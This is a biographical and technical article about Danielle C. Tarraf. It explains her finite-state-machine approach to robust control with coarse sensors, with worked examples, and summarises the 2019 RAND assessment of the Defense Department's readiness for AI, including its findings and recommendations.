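# Danielle C. Tarraf: her career and her work on control theory and military AI

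## Education, posts and honours

Danielle C. Tarraf is a control theorist who left a university career for defence research at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit US research institution. Most readers of AI policy know her as the lead author of RAND's 2019 assessment of how ready the US Department of Defense was to use AI. Some also know her from *An experiment in tactical wargaming with platforms enabled by artificial intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2025), a study of future land combat for which she and her colleagues rewrote the rules of a commercial tabletop wargame to include robotic and AI-equipped vehicles. For about ten years before she joined RAND, she proved theorems about machines with crude sensors and a small number of switch settings. She was not trained in policy or machine learning.

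### Control theory

Control theory is the mathematics of making a system behave as wanted by measuring it and acting on the measurements. In a car's cruise control, for example, a sensor reads the speed, and a controller compares it with the speed the driver set and opens or closes the throttle according to the difference. The car's speed changes, the sensor reads it again, and the cycle repeats. Control theorists call this cycle feedback and the thing under control (here the car) the plant.

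To reason about the cycle, they write the plant as an equation. Fan and Tarraf (2015), in *Finite Uniform Bisimulations for Linear Systems with Finite Input Alphabets*, started from a standard form:

x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t))

Here x is the state of the system, the numbers that describe it at a given moment, and u is the input that the controller applies. The function f turns the current state and input into the next state. A theorist can use this equation to study whether a given controller keeps the state within bounds, or how to design one that does. Sensors seldom measure the whole state, so the theorist may also need to work out how much of it can be reconstructed from the readings.

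An equation for a car's motion is never quite right, because the real car carries passengers, its tyres wear down, and the road slopes. In robust control, a branch of control theory, the designer sets a limit on how wrong the model may be, then looks for a controller that works for every system within that limit. Tarraf's research grew out of this branch. Her doctoral thesis, *A Finite State Machine Framework for Robust Analysis and Control* (2006), applied its ideas to hybrid systems, in which continuous motion and discrete switching interact. Her examples included cars, helicopters, chemical plants, air traffic control, internet congestion and networks of genes.

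For practical reasons, she narrowed the problem to plants whose sensors give only a few possible readings and whose actuators have only a few settings. Clever switching between several simple subsystems can produce complex behaviour at low cost and with little risk of failure. Engineers often have to accept coarse sensing because good sensors cost money and draw power, or because the network between sensor and controller can carry only a limited number of bits.

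### RAND, Lincoln Laboratory and the FFRDC

Two institutions in Tarraf's career do research for the US government through federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which private organisations or universities run on its behalf. Agencies sponsor these centers to meet long-term needs that their own staff or ordinary contractors could not meet as well. A center gets closer access to government plans and data than a normal supplier. In exchange, it accepts restrictions, chiefly that it must stay free of conflicts of interest and may not use its position to compete with private firms.

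RAND operates several FFRDCs for sponsors that include the Office of the Secretary of Defense, the Army, the Air Force and the Department of Homeland Security, but RAND as a whole is not one. It mostly produces analysis. Its publications do not necessarily reflect the opinions or policies of their sponsors, according to *RAND (Santa Monica CA)*, a directory entry from the National Institute of Corrections, a federal agency. This is relevant to Tarraf's best-known report, a RAND study of the Pentagon, because a Pentagon office sponsored it.

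All of Lincoln Laboratory, which MIT runs for the Department of Defense in Lexington, Massachusetts, is an FFRDC. It dates from 1951 and works on sensors, communications, cybersecurity, air and missile defence, space systems and other fields. In the laboratory's *R&D 100 Awards* (2022), its staff say that their focus on building working prototypes sets them apart from many national research laboratories. Their projects may well end in a piece of equipment, whereas RAND's typically end in a report.

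### Degrees and postdoctoral work

Tarraf earned a bachelor's degree (B.E.) in mechanical engineering from the American University of Beirut in 1996. She then earned a master's (S.M.) in 1998 and a doctorate in June 2006, both in the same subject at MIT. The title page of her doctoral thesis gives all three dates.

Tarraf's doctorate was in mechanical engineering, but her supervisors, Munther Dahleh and Alexandre Megretski, were professors of electrical engineering and computer science. She belonged to the Control Systems Group at MIT's Laboratory for Information and Decision Systems. The mechanical engineer H. Harry Asada chaired her committee and funded the earlier years of her doctoral work. In her acknowledgements, Tarraf credited Dahleh with introducing her to control theory, and Megretski with teaching her much of what she knew about it and steering her towards her research topic. This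 background makes it less surprising that her first faculty post was in an electrical engineering department.

Before that post, Tarraf did postdoctoral work at MIT and the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). The source for both positions is an undated biography from her RAND years, hosted by GovExec, a publisher of news about the US government, and it gives no dates for either. Caltech's repository holds *A Framework for Robust Stability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets*, a journal paper on the stability questions of her thesis. This is consistent with her being at Caltech in the years after 2006, though a repository entry is weak evidence that she worked there.

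### From Johns Hopkins to RAND

Tarraf then joined the Department of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Johns Hopkins University in Baltimore. She must have held a faculty post somewhere by 2010, because the National Science Foundation gave her a grant that year open only to junior faculty. Tarraf (2011), in *A Control-Oriented Notion of Finite State Approximation*, gave the Johns Hopkins department as her address, and she and her co-author Donglei Fan did so again in a paper from October 2015.

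A copy of the 2011 paper bears the date 17 October 2018 above the Johns Hopkins affiliation, which could wrongly suggest that she was still at the university then. She had left long before, and the date is most likely when software typeset the text again.

Tarraf left Johns Hopkins between October 2015 and July 2016. In the author note to *Output Observability of Systems Over Finite Alphabets with Linear Internal Dynamics*, a paper dated 10 July 2016, Fan and Tarraf (2016) referred to their time at Johns Hopkins in the past tense, and Tarraf described herself as a Visiting Scholar at the MIT Institute for Data, Systems, and Society. They also thanked the Air Force for a grant that supported them while they were at Johns Hopkins. The grant's number contains the digits 16, which usually indicate fiscal year 2016. That year began on 1 October 2015, so the grant also suggests that she left after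 that date.

Tarraf held a visiting appointment at MIT before she joined RAND, according to her biography at GovExec. She held that appointment on 10 July 2016 and was at RAND by 2019, when RAND published the assessment that she led, so she joined between those dates. Her biographies do not give a more precise date.

Tarraf held two other visiting posts before joining RAND. One was at the Institute for Systems Research of the University of Maryland, College Park, and the other was at the Air Force Research Laboratory, where she was a summer or visiting faculty fellow. The latter title suggests that she was a faculty member at the time, probably at Johns Hopkins.

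### Work at RAND

Tarraf is listed as an information scientist at RAND in GovExec's biography and as a senior information scientist in XPRIZE's *Danielle Tarraf*. A promotion would explain the difference, but neither biography is dated, so neither proves where she works now.

Her RAND work, for several sponsors in the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security, had two main themes. The first was modelling and analysing strategic interactions to inform decisions under uncertainty. In a strategic interaction, the result of one side's choice depends on what another side does, as when a state decides how to deter a rival without knowing the rival's intentions. Her stated interests included deterrence and foreign policy, as well as markets and market mechanisms, where buyers and sellers face the same kind of problem.

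This was still related to control theory. In her thesis, Tarraf had reduced the design of a robust controller to a min-max problem, which means choosing the action whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. In control theory, the worst outcome comes from disturbances and errors in the model. If they are replaced by an opponent who picks the most damaging reply, the problem has the form of a two-player game. Her RAND biography lists game theory among the fields that border on her research, along with theoretical computer science, optimization and machine learning, but it doesn't show whether she carried particular methods over from control theory.

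Her second theme was defence technology that depends on information. The biography's list is long:

- autonomy, meaning machines that act with little or no human direction;
- command and control, the means by which commanders direct their forces;
- intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance systems;
- communication networks;
- positioning, navigation and timing, the services that satellite systems such as GPS provide;
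- cyber and electronic warfare.

Many of these technologies contain the feedback loop that control theorists study. An uncrewed vehicle steers using sensor data, which an enemy can degrade or cut off by jamming the vehicle's radio link or satellite signal. The list has no separate entry for AI. The closest entry is autonomy, which Tarraf also named as one of the applications motivating her research in control theory.

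Her connection with XPRIZE, a nonprofit that runs prize competitions for new technology, is unclear. XPRIZE publishes the same short biography of her on its people pages and its annual report site, without stating her role. She may have judged entries or advised on a competition, but the listing is not evidence for either.

Reports that Tarraf later moved to MIT Lincoln Laboratory remain unconfirmed. She was the first of eight authors on the journal article about the wargame, published in 2025 in *The Journal of Defense Modeling and Simulation*, but its bibliographic record gives no affiliations.

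### Honours

Tarraf won two research awards early in her time as a professor, both of them competitive grants for proposed research. The first was a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US government funder of basic research outside medicine. Her XPRIZE biography dates it to 2010, and a 2016 paper by Fan and Tarraf acknowledges it as NSF CAREER grant 0954601. The programme is for junior faculty and considers teaching as well as research. In its 2008 call for proposals, NSF described its ideal recipient as a teacher-scholar who does outstanding research, teaches very well and uses each to strengthen the other. NSF also chooses its nominees for a presidential early-career award from the best of each year's new CAREER holders.

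The second award came from the Air Force Office of Scientific Research (AFOSR), which pays for basic research of interest to the Air Force. Its Young Investigator Research Program was open to scientists and engineers at US research institutions who had received a doctorate in the previous five years. AFOSR's announcement, Callier's *AFOSR Awards Grants to 43 Scientists and Engineers*, lists Tarraf among the winners, with a project to explore "an integrative theory of control and computation". AFOSR chose 43 of 242 proposals. The winners shared about $16.5 million, or some $384,000 each on average, to spend over three to five years. The announcement is undated, but Ohio State University's *McNamara Awarded Air Force's Young Investigator Research Program Grant* (2014), about another winner from the same round, gives the fiscal year as 2011, which matches the year in Tarraf's biography.

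One aim of the AFOSR programme, in Callier's account, was to give young researchers more opportunities to recognise the Air Force's mission and the technical challenges that come with it. Tarraf already had some acquaintance with both. An Air Force research grant had supported her doctoral thesis, and she held a fellowship at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The grant numbered for fiscal year 2016 continued the Air Force's support until about the time she left Johns Hopkins. This funding was for basic research, and her papers from those years are about abstract systems, not weapons. She had dealt with a military sponsor for more than a decade when RAND employed her to advise several of them.

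Tarraf is also a senior member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), the largest professional society in her field. This is the highest grade for which IEEE members can apply. Applicants need at least ten years of professional experience, a record of significant performance over at least five of them, and references from colleagues who hold a senior grade. Tens of thousands of engineers have met that standard. Her biographies do not list the rarer grade of Fellow, which IEEE grants only on nomination.

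## Control theory: proofs about systems with coarse sensors and switches

For her doctoral thesis, Tarraf set out to design controllers for systems with coarse sensors and switches, using a method of construction that would guarantee, with a proof, that each controller meets its specification. Control theorists call such controllers certified by design. Testing can't give this guarantee, because a controller tuned by hand may work from a thousand starting points and still fail from the next.

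Classical robust control gives guarantees of this kind, but she could not apply it directly. Its standard design method, H-infinity control, cannot limit the controller's output to a short list of settings, and she considered the design problem with that limit unsolved and probably unsolvable. The classical theory also adds and squares signals, which makes no sense for a sensor that reads either "empty" or "full". She kept the theory's approach of tolerating any model error up to a known bound, but replaced the usual linear model with a finite state machine, as Megretski had first proposed.

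### From the plant to a finite state machine

A finite state machine moves between a finite number of states according to its inputs. If q is the current state and u is the switch setting, the next state is f(q,u) and the predicted sensor reading is y = g(q,u).

In one of Tarraf's two constructions, the designer divides the plant's range of states into cells small enough that the sensor gives the same reading throughout each cell. Each state of the machine stands for a cell, or a union of cells, where the plant might be. The machine starts in the state for the union of all the cells. At each step it drops the cells that conflict with the latest reading, uses the plant's equation to compute where the plant could go from the rest, and enters the state for the smallest union of cells that covers the result. The plant's true state always lies in that union.

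The machine needs the sensor readings as an input because, in some plants, the starting state affects the readings forever. Tarraf's example was x(t+1) = ½x(t) + u(t), with a sensor that reads 0 when x is between −2 and 2, and 4 when x is between 2 and 6. If u is always 1, x rises towards 2 when it starts at 0 and falls towards 2 when it starts at 4. The two states become almost identical, but the sensor keeps reading 0 in the first case and 4 in the second. A machine that received only u would make the same prediction for both, so at every step it would be wrong about at least one of them.

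Even with the readings, the machine will sometimes mispredict. Tarraf represented these mistakes with a second system, Δ, whose output w is zero when the prediction matches the reading and some other symbol when it doesn't. The machine and Δ together reproduce the plant's readings exactly. Tarraf only bounded the mistakes rather than trying to model Δ, because Δ can be as complicated as the plant itself.

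### Gain, storage functions and negative cycles

Her bound takes the form of a gain. The designer picks a function ρ that scores inputs and a function μ that scores outputs. A system is ρ/μ gain stable if there is a finite number γ ≥ 0 such that, for every input signal and every output signal it can produce, the running sum

Σ [γρ(u(t)) − μ(y(t))], from t = 0 to T,

stays above some fixed floor however large T becomes. It works like a bank account with an overdraft limit: each input pays in γρ(u) and each output takes out μ(y). When neither score is ever negative, the smallest γ that works is the system's ρ/μ gain. If every input to Δ scores 1 and every mismatch scores 1, the gain of Δ is the worst-case share of wrong predictions over the long run.

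Every system is gain stable for some choice of the scores ρ and μ, so the property is informative only when the designer chooses scores that match the engineering goal.

To prove that a finite state machine has a gain of at most γ, it is enough to find a storage function. This is a function V that gives each state a non-negative number such that, for every state q and input u,

V(f(q,u)) − V(q) ≤ γρ(u) − μ(g(q,u)).

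The idea comes from Jan Willems's theory of dissipative systems, in which V corresponds to stored energy. Summing the inequality along any path cancels every value of V except the first and last. The running sum therefore never falls below the last value minus the first, and that difference has a lower limit because there are finitely many states. Tarraf also proved the converse, that a storage function exists if the machine has the gain property.

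The same question can be posed as a graph problem. Each state is a node, and each transition is an arrow with weight γρ(u) − μ(y). If some cycle of arrows has a negative total weight, an input that drives the machine around it forever pushes the running sum below any bound. If no cycle does, any long path consists of cycles with weights of zero or more, plus a remnant with fewer arrows than the machine has states, so the sum has a lower bound. Standard shortest-path algorithms can therefore check a value of γ by looking for negative-weight cycles. In the worst case, Tarraf's version takes a number of steps proportional to n² for a machine with n states and far fewer inputs. Repeating the check while halving the range of possible values finds the gain to any precision the designer wants.

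As an illustration, take a machine with two states, A and B, and let ρ(u) = u and μ(y) = y.

| State | Input | Next state | Output | Cost of the arrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | A | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | B | 1 | γ − 1 |
| B | 0 | A | 1 | −1 |
| B | 1 | B | 1 | γ − 1 |

The cycle from A to B and back has a total of γ − 2, so γ must be at least 2. At γ = 2 the other cycles have totals of 0 and 1, so the gain is exactly 2. The values V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 1 form a storage function, since the four inequalities become 0 ≤ 0, 1 ≤ 1, −1 ≤ −1 and 0 ≤ 1. The gain of 2 is reached when the system starts from A with the input 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on, because the output is then 1 at every step and has twice as many ones as the input.

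### Designing the controller

With a machine and an error bound in hand, the designer looks for a rule that assigns a switch setting to each state of the machine. The specification takes the form of a penalty μ(v) on a performance signal v, and the total penalty must stay bounded. When no outside disturbance acts on the plant, the rule has to keep this running sum above a floor, for any sequence of mismatches w:

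Σ [τμ_Δ(w) − μ(v) − τγρ_Δ(u)]

Here ρ_Δ and μ_Δ are the scores for Δ, γ is its gain bound, and τ is a positive weight the designer chooses. The error bound means that Σ [γρ_Δ(u) − μ_Δ(w)] is bounded below. Multiplying this sum by τ and adding it to the one above cancels the terms in u and w and leaves Σ −μ(v). That sum must also be bounded below, so the total penalty is finite. This is Tarraf's small-gain argument, and it holds for every Δ within the bound, including the real one. The machine's penalty is never lower than the plant's, so the guarantee also applies to the plant.

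Finding the rule is a min-max problem that assumes the worst possible w. The calculation starts by assigning every state a future cost of zero, then repeatedly replaces each state's cost with the worst-case cost of the best available setting, or with zero if that is larger. For a given τ, the costs converge exactly when a suitable rule exists. If no τ works, the designer builds a finer machine and tries again. The finished controller consists of a copy of the machine, which runs alongside the plant and receives the same settings and readings, and a table that gives the setting for each of the machine's states.

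### The test case: a double integrator

Tarraf tried the method on a double integrator, the equation of an object that slides without friction under a force. The force is k times the position, and no single value of k brings the object to rest at the origin. With k = −1, the object behaves like a weight on a spring and oscillates forever. With k = −3, the spring is stiffer, and the distance from the origin, measured in position and velocity together, shrinks while the object moves outwards and grows while the object returns. Switching between the two springs at the right moments can stabilise the object. Timing the switches is difficult because the sensor gives only the sign of the position, at fixed intervals, and the controller must keep the same spring until the next reading.

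Doubling both position and velocity changes neither the sensor reading nor the proportional effect of a switch, so the machine needs to track only an angle on a circle. Tarraf cut the circle into n equal arcs and used single arcs and runs of neighbouring arcs as states. She set the sampling time to 2π/n so the k = −1 spring turns the angle by exactly one arc per step.

| Choices of k | Arcs | Controller states | Sampling time | Bound on the gain of Δ | Proven rate R per step |
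|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or −3 | 10 | 91 | 0.6283 | 0.375 | 0.016 |
| −1 or −3 | 12 | 133 | 0.5236 | 0.3333 | 0.024 |
| −1 or −3 | 18 | 307 | 0.3491 | 0.3571 | 0.0275 |
| −1 or −0.5 | 8 | 56 | 0.7854 | 0.333 | 0.0153 |

A rate of R means the distance shrinks by a factor of 10^R per step, apart from a constant factor. The 91-state controller thus guarantees a tenfold reduction about every 63 steps, or 39 units of time. The 307-state controller guarantees one about every 36 steps, or 13 units of time. Tarraf noted that actual convergence is generally faster than these guarantees. For the springs with k = −1 and k = −3, ten arcs were the fewest for which she could prove convergence. The design calculation settled quickly, in 13, 16 and 24 rounds for the three machines.

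The error bound was higher with 18 arcs than with 12, so it did not fall steadily as the machines grew. However, the sampling time also changed, so the machines approximated different sampled plants. The better guarantee required more than three times as many states, even though the plant had only two continuous variables.

### A general definition and a general construction

In the thesis, the designer retries with a finer machine whenever a design fails. *A Control-Oriented Notion of Finite State Approximation*, whose journal version appeared in December 2012, gave this loop a formal basis. Tarraf defined a ρ/μ approximation as a whole sequence of machines, each with its own Δ, that meets three conditions:

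- The plant and the combination of machine and Δ have matching runs, with the same switch settings and sensor readings.
- The machine's performance score is never more favourable than the plant's, and it moves no further from the plant's score as the sequence goes on.
- The gain of Δ is finite and never increases along the sequence.

She proved that a controller designed for any one machine in the sequence, with its error bound included, also works on the plant.

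Her example was a water tank 30 cm high, with a sensor that shows only whether the level is above or below the middle. The controller can pump water in or drain it out, and must bring the level to between 22.5 and 25 cm and hold it there. The sensor reads "full" throughout that band and well beyond it on both sides. Machines based on 6 and 12 intervals failed, but one based on 24 intervals had an error bound of zero and led to a controller with 190 states. The 24 intervals probably worked because one step of pumping moves the level by 1.25 cm, exactly the width of one interval. When the reading changes, the level must be within 1.25 cm of the middle, and from there the controller can in effect count steps.

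The machines for the tank were designed specifically for that system. Tarraf (2013) gave a general method for building such machines in *An Input-Output Construction of Finite State ρ/μ Approximations for Control Design*, which appeared in a journal in December 2014. Each state of the i-th machine is a record of the last i switch settings and sensor readings. The method assigns each record the worst performance of any plant state that fits it. With m settings and p readings, the number of possible records of length i lies between mⁱ and mⁱpⁱ. For a two-way switch and a two-valued sensor, there are between 1,024 and about a million possible records of length ten.

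Tarraf also reduced the number of symbols that Δ needs. The minimum for a sensor with p readings is p symbols, so ten readings need ten symbols rather than the 46 given by the formula in her thesis. This shortens the design calculation, which has to consider every symbol at every state. She also proved that if any finite state machine can predict the readings perfectly after an initial period, some machine in her sequence does too, a property she called semi-completeness.

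### How well a finite machine can predict

The recipe left open how good the predictions can get. Fan and Tarraf studied this question in their 2016 paper on observability, which in control theory means being able to work out a system's state from its inputs and outputs. They first showed that no fixed-length record of finite-valued signals can identify the state exactly, because there are only finitely many such records but uncountably many possible starting states. So they asked how well an observer can predict the next reading.

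For plants with linear dynamics, they found conditions under which a finite observer makes no mistakes after a fixed time. In one set of conditions, the starting state must be bounded and no unstable part of the motion can affect the output. The effect of the inputs must also keep the output a minimum distance from every threshold of the sensor.

One of their examples shows that stability alone is not enough. In it, x(t+1) = ½x(t) + u(t), the inputs are 0, 1 and −1, and the sensor shows only whether x is at least 0.5. After many zeros, the input 1 followed by 0 leaves x just above or just below the threshold, depending on the sign of the last non-zero input before the zeros. An observer that stores the last few non-zero inputs makes only finitely many mistakes on any run, but no single deadline for the last mistake holds for all runs.

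This example is a problem for the semi-completeness result, because Tarraf's proof assumes that a perfect predictor has such a deadline. A record of the last i steps loses the crucial input whenever the run of zeros is longer than i, and the machine can then keep making mistakes indefinitely. The theorem appears to need the common deadline as an extra condition.

For some plants, no observer of any size can bring the error gain arbitrarily close to zero. Fan and Tarraf showed this for x(t+1) = 2x(t) + u(t), with inputs 0, 2 and −2 and the same sensor. Tarraf had already doubted, in a footnote to her recipe, that every system has an arbitrarily close finite approximation.

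### Exact equivalents and the rival approach

For some plants, a finite state machine can be more than an approximation. In their 2015 paper, Fan and Tarraf looked for a finite uniform bisimulation, which divides a plant's states into finitely many classes (at least two) so that each input sends all members of a class into a single class. The machine can then follow the plant from class to class without error.

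Suppose x(t+1) = ¼x(t) + u(t), where u is 0 or 1. If x starts in the interval from 0 to ⅓ or the interval from 1 to 4/3, an input of 0 always sends it to the first interval and an input of 1 to the second. These two intervals are the classes. If ½ replaces ¼, the corresponding intervals run from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2, with no gap between them. Fan and Tarraf proved that a linear system has an exact finite equivalent on part of the state space if the system is stable, zero is among its inputs, and the states that the inputs can produce fall into separate pieces, as they do when the coefficient is ¼. They also showed that unstable systems have no such equivalent, provided that the classes are not too irregular and the class around zero is bounded and contains a neighbourhood of zero. These results concern only the plant's states and inputs, and do not show that a coarse sensor could tell the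 classes apart.

The main rival to Tarraf's method is based on bisimulation, an idea from computer science. It uses a finite model whose state trajectories match those of the plant (bisimulation) or include them (simulation), either exactly or to within a set distance. Tarraf compared the two approaches in 2012. Both produce controllers that are certified by design, and both can measure the quality of an approximation. As she described it, the rival approach typically assumes that the controller can observe the full state, and it needs a second stage to adapt the finite controller to the plant. A simulation can also reproduce the plant's behaviour using different inputs from the plant's own, which matters when creating a design, though little when checking a finished one. Her method works from coarse readings, yields a finite controller directly, and ties the approximation error to the performance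 of the final system.

The rival approach had an advantage in specifying goals, because its users had already handled some written in temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "visit A, then B, and never enter C". Tarraf left the question of how far gain conditions could express such goals to future work, and said that the answer would help to settle the merits of her approach. This comparison is Tarraf's own and describes the field in 2012. Even on her account, the case for bisimulation is strong when the plant's full state is measurable and the task is a sequence of goals. Her approach has the stronger case when the sensor is the main limitation.

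### Limits of the method

Tarraf acknowledged that the method is conservative. The bound on Δ assumes a mistake every time one is possible, and it allows for combinations of settings and readings that the plant could never produce. A failed design therefore does not prove that no controller exists. The designer also learns the error bound only after building the machine, and so cannot tell in advance how many states a task will need.

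Checking a gain takes polynomial time in the number of the machine's states, but that number can grow exponentially with the length of the record in one construction and with the number of cells in the other. On the circle, Tarraf avoided the worst of this growth because only runs of neighbouring arcs could occur. The calculation that finds the controller was fast in her examples, but in theory it can never finish even when a solution exists. She called the input-output procedure conceptual and did not address its computational problems.

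The general definition allows for outside disturbances, but her methods for building the machines do not. The double integrator and the water tank are small examples, tested only in simulation. Most importantly, the proofs apply only when the designer knows the plant's equations. If the real plant departs from those equations, the guarantee holds only if the designer has included the difference in the error bound. The theorems do not cover a system that learns its behaviour from data, as much military AI does, unless someone can supply a model of it.

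## The 2019 RAND assessment of the Pentagon's readiness for AI

Much of the AI that Tarraf assessed at RAND learns from data in this way. A main finding of her team's 2019 study of the Defense Department was that nobody had a reliable way to check such systems. The study drew on interviews and historical cases, so its conclusions are judgements and lack the certainty of her theorems.

### The commission

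Congress asked for the study in section 238(e) of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2019, which became law on 13 August 2018. The section gave the Pentagon official coordinating AI one year to review advances in the field and the department's competitiveness in it, and to recommend improvements. In December 2018 Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC), asked RAND for an independent assessment. The Pentagon had set up the JAIC in mid-2018 to spread AI through the department. *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a report with 24 authors, presented the results.

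In January 2019 the RAND team met the congressional staffers who had drafted the section. The staffers said they wanted to know whether the department was well placed to build and buy AI. Despite the word "competitiveness", they did not want a comparison with rival states. They already had plenty of reports on the technology and its possible uses, and thought some "myth busting" would be more useful.

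The team therefore assessed the department's "posture", meaning how well placed it was to build or buy AI, test it, field it and sustain it at scale. It did not adopt a definition of AI, because its interviewees disagreed about one and because definitions based on particular techniques soon go out of date. It divided posture into six dimensions:

- organisation: vision, strategy, money and the authority of each office;
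- advancement: research, prototypes and testing;
- adoption: buying, fielding and maintaining AI, and changing doctrine and procedures to suit it;
- innovation: the department's internal culture and its ways of bringing in outside ideas;
- data: the data themselves, the rules for using them, and storage and computing;
- talent: recruiting, keeping and developing people.

The team later discussed advancement and adoption together because development continues after an AI system enters service. Developers may have to retrain the system every few days or even hours.

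### Interviews, case studies and budget data

The team held 102 interviews: 59 in the Defense Department, nine elsewhere in the federal government, 25 in industry and nine at universities. Most lasted about an hour. Interviewers worked from prepared questions but could pursue other subjects as they arose. They took notes instead of recording, and promised not to identify or quote anyone.

The companies included Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Boeing and Lockheed Martin. The team also approached banks, because they use AI for a similarly wide range of tasks, and hospitals, because they too run computer systems from several contractors.

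Six historical case studies covered the department's earlier work on AI, its software development, its cyber posture, its adoption of drones, the "offset strategy" of countering an enemy's numbers with better technology, and Big Safari, an Air Force programme known for acquiring equipment quickly. The team used the drone case to argue for measurable goals and the offset strategy case to argue for involving users early in development.

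The team also analysed the department's AI investments, using budget data for 2019 and 2020. RAND has not publicly released the annex containing that analysis.

### Three classes of military AI

To judge how soon the department could use AI widely, the team asked four questions about each application. How much control does the user have over its surroundings? How plentiful are data, computing power and communications? How fast must it work? What happens if it fails? The answers place it roughly in one of three overlapping classes, which Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues (2021), in *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence*, summarised with their forecasts:

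| | Enterprise AI | Mission-support AI | Operational AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical use | Managing health records | Project Maven, which helps analysts study drone video | AI inside weapon systems |
| Surroundings | Tightly controlled | In between | Changing and hostile |
| Resources | Ample | In between | Scarce |
| Tempo | Slow | In between | Fast |
| Effects of failure | Possibly negligible | In between | Casualties, strategic harm |
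| Expected use at scale, from 2019 | Within 5 years | 5–10 years for most uses | Over 10 years for most uses |

The forecasts assumed sustained investment and covered use across the department, so individual systems could arrive sooner. They were also about new technology; the team classed the Aegis naval combat system and the Patriot missile defence system, both in service for decades, as operational AI.

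The long waits reflected the state of deep learning in 2019. Deep learning trains many-layered neural networks, usually on large sets of labelled examples, and had brought rapid progress in recognising images and speech. But small changes to an input could fool these networks, and a network built for one task often failed at another. Networks could easily recognise cats in pictures from the web by then, but might not yet have been able to recognise missile launchers on a battlefield in real time.

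Commercial developers also had different goals from the military. A search company usually wants high precision, meaning that most of the results it shows are relevant. A military analyst searching satellite images for missile launchers needs high recall, meaning that the system finds most of the launchers in the images. Suppose the images contain 100 launchers. A system that flags 50 objects, all of them launchers, has a precision of 100% but misses half the targets. One that flags 300 objects and finds 95 launchers has a precision of 32%, but is probably more useful to an analyst who can discard the false alarms.

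### What the team found

Tarraf and colleagues concluded that the department's posture was "significantly challenged" on all six dimensions. They gave no scores in the public report, which makes it hard for a later study to measure improvement since then.

Many of the organisational problems concerned the JAIC. It was supposed to coordinate every AI initiative costing more than $15 million a year, but it could not direct the military services' spending or stop a programme, so in practice it could do little more than catalogue the initiatives. It had no five-year plan, and its mission of scaling AI across the department was too vague to guide one. People inside and outside the Pentagon were unsure what the JAIC was for. The department's 2018 AI strategy was ambitious but had no baselines or metrics for judging progress. The Army and Air Force strategies also lacked them and had different priorities,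 with the Army concentrating on combat uses and the Air Force on data and infrastructure.

The department often failed to collect data, and much of what it had was hard to use. Some offices resisted sharing because they feared a security breach or because holding data gave them influence. Records often lacked context. Tarraf and colleagues gave the example of a database that lists the number of tanks at a base without specifying whether that means working tanks, tanks assigned to one unit or every tank there. When contractors processed the department's data, it could be unclear who owned the result.

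The department also had no agreed way to identify its AI specialists, who were spread across job categories such as operations research and software development. It hired slowly and could not match private salaries, although most interviewees thought its mission would attract people. Researchers in different services mostly learned of each other's work through personal contacts, and the department's long, complex contracting process discouraged start-ups.

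Verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E) check that a system is built correctly, suits its purpose and performs safely. The team judged the state of the art for AI "nowhere close to ensuring the performance and safety" of applications, especially in safety-critical systems. Mathematical proof, the basis of Tarraf's certified-by-design controllers, rarely scales to large systems. Simulation can handle more of them but provides weaker evidence, and either method may omit something important about the real world. With machine learning, engineers must check the training data as well as the model.

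Some industry interviewees preferred to monitor systems in use. Monitoring works only if someone notices a fault early enough, the damage is tolerable and the system can be switched off. A missile defence system under attack might meet none of these conditions.

### The 11 recommendations

Five of the recommendations would change authority and planning. The main one was to give the department's AI offices powers and resources that matched their mission, and the team offered two options. The JAIC could receive authority over budgets and staff in the services. This would probably require Congress to act, and would go against a recent reform that had returned power over procurement to the services. Alternatively, each service could create or strengthen a central AI office and send a representative to a council chaired by the JAIC's director. This option would fit existing rules.

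The team also recommended that the JAIC and the services' AI offices write five-year plans with baselines and metrics, and that the JAIC organise technical workshops and regular reviews of AI spending. It advised the JAIC to concentrate first on enterprise AI, which was less exciting than AI for combat but more likely to succeed. The data systems and habits that enterprise AI required would later help with the other classes of AI.

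RAND recommended that the department work with industry and universities on the science and practice of verification, validation, testing and evaluation (VVT&E), and that every funded AI project set aside money for it. It also recommended bringing researchers, developers and users together, perhaps through experimental units in each service that would try out prototypes.

The team recommended that the department collect and share more data, and that its chief data officer consider releasing some data sets to outside researchers. The last recommendation was to let AI specialists move more easily between civilian, reserve and active-duty posts, and between the department and outside employers. People the team interviewed in industry had said that these specialists expected to change roles or employers every two to four years.

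### Tarraf's own statements

RAND published the report on 17 December 2019, and Tarraf commented on it in a press release. One of her remarks circulated in two versions. According to FedScoop's *Pentagon lacks tools, support to scale AI, says RAND report*, she considered "many AI applications" to be "not ready yet for prime time in safety-critical systems". The fuller quotation in MeriTalk, another government technology news site, shows that she was referring to deep learning approaches, which she called "brittle and artisanal". The narrower version makes more sense, since the military had long used older forms of AI in systems such as Aegis.

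Tarraf also said that the JAIC lacked the authorities and resources to carry out its mission. In the report, she and her colleagues were more cautious about resources. They wrote that they had no basis for judging the amount of the JAIC's funding, and objected mainly to the lack of long-term commitments. In a comment quoted by ExecutiveGov, Tarraf linked deep learning's dependence on large, labelled data sets to the need to change the department's culture.

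Tarraf said more about the technology in an undated interview with the CDA Institute, a Canadian defence think tank. She referred to leading the study "last year", which suggests the interview took place in 2020. In *The Digital Battlefield*, she described a robust system as one whose performance does not change drastically with small changes in its inputs, a definition close to the concerns of her earlier research. She compared some deep learning systems to a wheel known to work only on a flat floor between 69 and 71 degrees Fahrenheit. She added that engineers might not know whether temperature and terrain were the only conditions that mattered.

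She thought that "technically we are a long way off" from operational AI. Programs had beaten people at Go, but Go players take turns and can see the whole board, which isn't true of opponents on a battlefield. She also cited self-driving cars, which still struggled outside narrow conditions after at least $16 billion of research, even though they could use maps and satellite navigation that an army might not have.

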